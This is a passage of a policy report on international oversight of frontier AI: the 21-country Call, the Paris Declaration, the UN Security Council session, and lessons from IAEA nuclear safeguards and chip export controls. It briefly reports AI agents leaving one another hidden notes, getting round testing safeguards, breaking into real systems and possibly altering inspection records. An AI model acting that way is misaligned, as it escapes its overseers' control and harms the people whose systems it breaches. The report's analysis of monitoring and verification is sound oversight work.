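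The dialogue could handle near misses better than the channel, because officials would have time to compare cases. The UN panel points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If Chinese developers have also found agents leaving one another notes, American developers would benefit from knowing, and vice versa. But to share such findings, both sides would have to admit to embarrassing failures at competing companies.

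Neither arrangement would have helped Australia, which is not a party to either. Under a rule like the 1986 convention's, the United States, once it knew of the breach, would have had to notify Australia as the affected state. Instead, the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

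## The United Nations and the call by 21 countries for a new international body

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries, including Anthony Albanese of Australia, asked governments to share reports of serious AI incidents and to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told the Australian government about the agent in its health portal. The leaders' statement is not legally binding, and neither the United States nor China has signed it. Two days after the statement's launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, where the American delegate rejected any new structure of global governance.

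### What the Call asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the initiative. Støre invited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message, and Carney accepted within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Stubb's office published the text of the call on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. When the Dutch government released it a day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries.

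The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
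- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can drop a requirement that it sets for itself. The European Commission can already enforce a testing duty by law. Most of the other signatories would need new laws, which the Call does not mention. Testing before deployment would also come too late to prevent the events that prompted the Call. The leaders cite AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems, and the best-known cases happened during the tests.

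The 21 countries called for an institution that would "enable verification". Press summaries say it would verify compliance, which is a stronger role. The institution could enable verification by publishing methods or training national inspectors, but to verify compliance it would need its own inspectors and a right to enter laboratories. The vaguer phrase was probably easier for 21 governments to accept.

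Someone would also have to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether the company's models had passed its early-warning threshold for automated research. If developers make that decision, the institution will convene states only when a company wants it to. The Call doesn't say what the states would do once they met. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

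### Who did not sign

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, although all six had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on frontier AI, in 2023.

France gave no reason for not signing the Call. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France's AI minister had not commented, and warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France's next actions support that caution. It convened the Security Council meeting, and on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks that produced another statement, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). France, the UK and Japan signed it, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration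 lists the Call among the efforts that helped prepare for cooperation.

The Paris text goes further than the Call in one respect, because developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models during training and internal use, before release. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses such as the notes OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another in May.

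Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The text proposes no new institution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. Scott Bessent joined the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

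India's reasons for staying out of the Call are unclear. In Seoul in 2024, it signed a ministerial statement, listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, recognising that frontier AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The United States, under President Biden, also signed it, but China did not.

### What the Security Council heard

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to bring in Bengio and the heads of three AI companies on the 23rd. Xinhua summarised their requests, and *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports Bengio's call for licensing.

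| Speaker | What he asked for | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and shared reporting; agreements that promote AI that is safe by design | No accepted test can tell a licensing authority that a model is safe |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capability and risk; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Governments may prefer to keep some vulnerabilities for their own spies |
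| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; common tests and notice of serious incidents | States would need access to closely guarded models |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did; more open-source tools | Traces can contain trade secrets and working methods of attack |

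All four wanted better reporting of incidents, so that is the most likely subject for a first agreement. They differed more on who should have powerful AI. Delangue thought the greatest danger was "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, so he wanted to spread the tools widely. Licensing would instead limit who may build the most capable models. The choice depends largely on whether defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the same model, which probably varies by field. For example, a defender can use a model to find and repair faulty software within hours, but nobody can repair human biology that quickly.

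Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This standard is stricter than anything in the White House accord his company signed six days later. Judging by METR's October review, Anthropic might not have met it.

Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but he said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The companies have said they would slow down if competition allowed it, but Bengio argued that they already can.

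### The American refusal and the Chinese offer

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. In the same speech he warned of a "drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that Washington would "totally reject" centralised international control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026) contrasts even with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

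In June 2026, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered an alternative, urging countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant partnerships among free-market economies that help each of them contribute to new technology. He argued that governments should approach AI as an opportunity before considering restrictions, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Poorer countries may find this attractive if it brings them chips and models sooner than a UN process would. The American position is also self-interested, because most leading developers are American and a world inspectorate would mostly inspect American companies.

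The United States accepts some monitoring. It has agreements with its own developers and has promised to set up an incident channel with China. It can change or leave any of these arrangements without asking a third country.

China took the opposite side at the Council and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That framework matters to Beijing because each state has one vote in the General Assembly and China has many partners among developing countries. China has no such advantage with a text drafted by Norway, Finland and like-minded countries.

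China is also setting up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before governments signed its founding agreement. Li presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries better access to AI, and did not propose inspecting laboratories. If both this organisation and the one in the Call are created, they could have separate standards and lists of incidents.

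The extent of China's support for oversight is unclear. While the United States blocks global governance, China can endorse it with little risk of being bound by it, and China has given no public sign that it would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. An American offer to accept inspection if China did the same would test whether both governments are willing to be inspected, but neither government has made such an offer to the other.

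### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two permanent processes for AI, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses existing research and reports once a year. It may also write shorter briefs, such as the one on the July breach, but it does not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, is a yearly meeting of all member states that companies and researchers also attend.

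Neither body can compel anyone to do anything. The panel cannot demand documents, question a company's staff or test an unreleased model. It was able to describe the July breach in detail because OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research had published so much about it. If a company hid an incident, the panel would probably have nothing to assess. The dialogue lets a small country question a large one in public, but it ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

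Still, the panel published its brief about two months after the breach, in time for the General Assembly, so a UN body can work quickly when its members are scientists who don't have to negotiate each sentence for their governments. AI also gets much more attention at the UN than it used to. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

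### Britain's plan for the G20

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, for 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the UK would seek a single set of global standards. On 12 November the UK also agreed to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance with Norway, one of the Call's founders, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

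All six governments missing from the Call belong to the G20, so Britain would have both the United States and China in the talks there. The Financial Stability Board is also a good precedent. The G20 set it up at the London summit of April 2009, during the financial crisis, to coordinate rules for banks and review how countries apply them. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018 and now proposes a global "technology stability" body for AI, a name that seems to echo the board's. The board cannot compel its members to do anything, but regulators take its standards seriously because they helped write them.

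The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or permanent staff. In 2009 every member had just suffered from the same crisis and wanted common rules, but the United States, one of the two most important members, has said it doesn't want them for AI. Britain could probably overcome American objections to a common format for incident reports, since the United States has already accepted the idea of incident alerts with China. An institution with its own powers doesn't look achievable in 2027 unless the American position changes.

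### What kind of institution?

The Call leaves the form of the institution open. Four models dominate the discussion, and each has a precedent in another field.

| Model | Precedent | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Gives governments shared facts without entering a laboratory | Depends on what companies and researchers publish |
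| Standards body | International Civil Aviation Organization | Can update technical rules without a new treaty | Governments have to apply the rules themselves |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency | Can catch a false statement | Needs the consent of the states it inspects |
| Club of willing states | Financial Action Task Force | Can start without the United States or China | Leaves out the states where most developers work |

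The climate precedent for an AI panel is mixed. Governments set up the climate panel in 1988 and adopted a treaty in 1992, so agreed facts can lead to agreed rules fairly soon. But emissions kept rising for decades, because governments that accepted the science still disagreed about who should bear the cost of cutting them. AI also differs from climate because private companies hold much of the best evidence, whereas anyone can measure the air.

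Aviation is a promising model for an international AI body. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, which oversee the airlines. Other countries can then restrict flights from a state whose regulator falls short. An AI body like this would check whether CAISI or the EU's AI Office could do its job, and would never need to see a model's weights. It would currently find both understaffed, and its most useful early achievement might be to embarrass Washington and Brussels into paying for more staff. It would also have to write standards while researchers still disagree about how to test for misalignment. A bad standard could be worse than none if companies used it to claim that a dangerous model was safe.

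An international inspectorate would come closest to checking what companies say. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had both successes and failures over several decades, but it grew out of an American proposal and had Soviet support. An AI inspectorate without the United States and China could visit many countries but would find little frontier AI development there.

The club avoids that problem by starting with the states that want to join. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks become more cautious about dealing with those countries even if they never joined the task force. Signatories of the Call could likewise make safety reports a condition of selling AI in their markets. They have some bargaining power, since they include Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, where ASML, the only maker of the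 machines that print the most advanced chips, is based. But many signatories rely on American models and several on American troops, so they may hesitate to shut out a company that the White House wants to protect.

A club that adopts common standards seems the most likely of these to begin work soon, because it needs the fewest signatures. Its members could admit the United States or China later, although a country that joined late would want to rewrite the rules.

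### Treaty time and AI time

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". They can be slow. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in Geneva, on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

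The day before, METR had reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons would double about 6.7 times in two years, roughly a hundredfold increase. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

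Negotiators who began today might write a treaty requiring inspection of any model that could do a month's work (about 160 hours) on its own. On this trend, models would pass that threshold in about nine months, while the treaty was still a draft. A fixed threshold or a list of named models could therefore be out of date before anyone signed it.

The hundredfold figure is uncertain, though. In 2025, METR estimated a doubling every seven months, which would give only about an elevenfold increase in two years. No such trend can last, because a doubling every 3.6 months over the 13 years that the weapons talks took would produce models able to do tasks that take a person longer than the universe has existed. METR also measured mostly software tasks, and a model that can do tasks a hundred times longer isn't necessarily a hundred times more dangerous.

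A treaty can take less time than the weapons talks, which dragged on because major military powers disagreed about whether they wanted rules. Governments adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously passed a resolution requiring every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, about seven months after the United States proposed it. Amodei's ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could also be adopted through a Security Council resolution, provided that none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

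In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026, the deadline alone had not produced an agreement.

Negotiators can also write a treaty whose terms can be updated as they become outdated. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, member states can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty could let its members revise capability thresholds in the same way, perhaps every few months, but they would need a permanent staff who could test the latest models and propose new thresholds.

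## Nuclear safeguards: what decades of inspection have caught and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends foreign inspectors into countries to check whether their governments are telling the truth about nuclear material. No AI arrangement does this yet, so people who want an AI inspectorate usually start from the IAEA. Its checks, known as *safeguards*, rest mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to build any and to accept inspections, and in return they could expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

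### How the IAEA checks a country

Inspection starts with the country's own declaration. The government lists its nuclear facilities, describes the layout of each one and reports what material it holds. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory each facility has to submit, which lists the type of material, its quantity, its form (pellets or powder, for example), its location and any changes since the last inventory.

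Inspectors then check the sums. The opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the closing stock. The IAEA calls any difference *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 210 kg left, but it counts 207 kg. Somebody may have taken the missing 3 kg, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Measurement error is a serious problem at large plants because a state could hide a diversion within it. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's estimate.

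Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal is intact, they may not need to measure the container's contents again. During routine inspections, they compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items and measure a sample of them. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away. A laboratory can tell from these particles how highly the uranium was enriched.

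If the findings don't match the declaration, the director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors, which can find the country in breach. The agency's statute then requires the board to inform the UN Security Council, as four Western governments noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Only the council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

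### How much material, and how soon

The agency can't look for every missing gram, so it uses a *significant quantity* as its threshold, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, and aims to detect the diversion within about that time. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

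| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
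| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium still applied last year, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency may allow itself longer in a country where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

These figures depend on politics as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. An AI agency would also be tempted to choose thresholds it could afford to check.

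In the early 2020s the IAEA had fewer than 300 inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of about €150 million a year. The agency reported carrying out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. One large AI data centre costs many times that annual budget, so money need not be the main obstacle to a similar body for AI. Hiring might be harder, since CAISI and the EU's AI Office are already short of qualified staff.

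### Iraq: nothing missing from the declared stock

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and correctly found that the declared material was in place. But Iraqi scientists were also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors had never heard of. One of their methods used huge electromagnets, a technique the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War.

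The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away. Investigators later discovered that Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq might have extracted the uranium before anyone noticed.

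Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked whether declarations were correct. In 1993 it started a programme to check whether they were also complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

The protocol is voluntary. In 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

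Inspectors in Iraq also got a difficult question right. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search found no such programme either.

### North Korea: a lie detected, and a bomb anyway

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so a laboratory can estimate when someone separated it. The samples pointed to several operations instead of one, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores.

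The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It now has around 50 warheads by common estimates.

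Safeguards did not stop North Korea from building the bomb, but they exposed its false declaration within months, 14 years before its first test. The freeze that followed held back its plutonium programme for eight of those years. But the inspections were not backed by any response that North Korea would find worse than giving up the bomb. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem with much less time to act, because a model may go from early warning signs to dangerous abilities in months.

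### Iran: losing sight of a known stock

The IAEA's board first referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, as Ynet recalls, after the discovery of nuclear work that Iran had kept secret. A deal in 2015 gave inspectors unusually wide access, which Iran has since withdrawn in stages:

| | January 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Regular inspections | Regular inspections | No access |
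| Enriched uranium | Verified stock | Largely verified stock | Size and location unknown |
| Workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Monitoring | No access | No access |
| Undeclared places | Short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol | No such visits | No such visits |
| Bushehr power plant | Regular inspections | Regular inspections | Inspections with interruptions |

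The IAEA reported that in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

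At that point, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it can't check. By November 2026, the agency had gone 17 months without verifying material that it aims to check every month.

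The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and they still don't know whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Commercial satellite images showed the agency regular traffic around tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Such images can give inspectors a reason to ask for access but cannot show how much uranium is inside.

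Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its obligations. It has since managed only a few visits to Bushehr, the only place it inspected in the quarter before its November meeting (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's complaint has some merit, since one of the governments demanding access had bombed the sites. Other states may also conclude that declaring a facility reveals its location to an enemy.

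The IAEA board waited 15 months before reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, hoping that Iran would cooperate. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers concrete action unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto any action in the Council. Inspection has still been useful, because without it outsiders would know much less about how much uranium is unaccounted for.

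### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no agency inspects their laboratories. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

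Inspectors might have missed the Soviet programme too. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and a small sample of bacteria is enough to grow a large stock. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection protocol, which it said would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. But without inspections, the Soviet government didn't even have to keep false records. Pasechnik's role makes the whistleblower channels that the EU's AI Office has opened look more valuable.

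Training a frontier AI model resembles enriching uranium, because it takes scarce, bulky equipment, but the finished model is more like a bacterial culture, because anyone with a copy can make more.

### Which nuclear tools would work for AI?

Krawec does not argue for or against an "IAEA for AI". Instead, the study goes through 24 of the agency's tools and asks how hard each would be to adapt, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. It discusses three in detail:

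| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information on nuclear activities | Public database of model releases, research, leaks and chip shipments | High; independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | More disclosure of incidents, outside audits and test results | Medium; depends on the companies |
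| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre | Low; needs an authority that can demand it |

A database would take little staff time to maintain. IAEA software collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting it. A version for AI incidents could help researchers notice that several companies had reported similar ones, but it would not reveal incidents that a company had not disclosed.

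Krawec considers the inventory the least feasible of the three, but it matters most to the IAEA, which describes material accounting as the measure of "fundamental importance" and uses the others to supplement it. The parts of the IAEA's system that AI researchers could copy now would therefore leave them relying largely on public information, without access to the facilities themselves.

Krawec also recommends comparing information from different sources, as the IAEA does with government reports, its own inspections and public information. Such comparisons helped expose North Korea, where the declaration, the samples and the satellite photographs did not agree. The method carries over well to AI, where an inspector could compare a company's account of its training runs with chip deliveries, electricity use and what employees say.

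### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are the closest equivalent of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Few factories make them, and inspectors can count them. But it would be hard to set a "significant quantity" of chips. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 chips for 90 days, or half as many for 180 days. If better methods halved the compute needed for the same abilities, 1,600 chips would be enough for 90 days. By contrast, the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium has been 25 kg since at least 1980.

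Like reactors, data centres are large and need a lot of power and cooling, so satellites can find the biggest ones. But used reactor fuel keeps a physical record of how the operator ran the reactor, and the plutonium at Yongbyon contained evidence that North Korea could not easily alter. A chip that trained a dangerous model last year looks the same as one that streamed films. Inspectors would therefore need digital records, which the operator or a capable AI agent might be able to change.

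The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Material accounting depends on theft leaving a shortfall, such as 8 kg of plutonium missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A monthly inspection would be far too late to stop this, and even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal it. Nuclear-style accounting could help to control who trains frontier models, but not who has them afterwards.

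The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, for example in Japan, and the government answers to the agency for them. Private ownership of AI developers is therefore less of an obstacle to international inspection than critics often suggest. A government could answer for its AI companies in the same way if it had the legal power to make them cooperate and knew what they were doing. For frontier AI, the US government still relies on voluntary agreements.

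Krawec notes that critics usually reject the comparison because of differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of states. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, for example, call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI because they see AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon. This objection is strong because weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so a large undeclared stock is alarming in itself, whereas a large stock of chips may belong to a bank or a film studio. Governments would first have to agree to forbid or limit something specific that inspectors could check, such as training above a certain size without a test, because inspectors could not check a general promise to develop AI safely.

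The nuclear system also inspects its most powerful members least. The United States and China, two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, voluntarily open only selected civilian facilities to the IAEA. An AI agency with the same exemption would barely inspect the two countries where most frontier models come from. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for these two countries. Under it, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years monitoring the gates of a missile plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia.

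## Checking where AI chips are and what they compute

Most proposals for verifying rules on frontier AI start with the chips, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones and developers keep thousands of them together in large data centers that use a lot of electricity. The United States has spent years trying to control where these chips go, with mixed results. Finding out what the chips compute is harder, and nobody has yet built a complete system for it.

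### How big a hidden data centre would be

A chip like Nvidia's H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server, the network and the cooling. The table uses that figure and a training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 29 days |
| 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 90 days |
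| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 9½ months |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much power as about 115,000 American homes. It needs a high-voltage connection and rows of cooling equipment that show up on satellite images, so it is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial building and may look like one from above.

Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on the largest training runs. In 90 days, 100,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the EU's threshold. But a developer could reach the threshold in the same time at a site that uses no more power than a factory. These sites will get smaller as chips do more work per watt.

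### What American export controls have caught

The United States has made the largest attempt so far to control where AI chips go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. Since November 2023, suppliers have also needed a licence to sell such chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. BIS reminded exporters of this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The controls are meant to keep technology from China, not to check anyone's safety promises, but they show how well a government can track chips after a sale.

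The number of restricted chips thought to have reached China suggests that monitoring can't track chips very well. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kW each, that would be about a million chips. The true number could be much lower, because newer chips draw more power and the estimate relies on one firm's data. But even a tenth as many would fill the 140 MW site in the table.

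In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. If each chip costs about $40,000, including its share of the server's cost, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 60,000 chips, or 6% of the million.

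The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has gone on longer. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China (ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). House Democrats are asking for records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department had deliberately ignored smuggling. If that is true, better tracking would not have been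 enough, because officials already had a suspect and did too little.

Some violations have had few consequences for the chips' recipients. Under the May 2026 guidance, data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains.

The American government has also relaxed some of its export restrictions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to send China Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The bureau now decides case by case. This makes smuggling harder to recognise, because an H200 in Shenzhen may be there legally. An inspector would need the chip's serial number and sales record to tell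 whether it was.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

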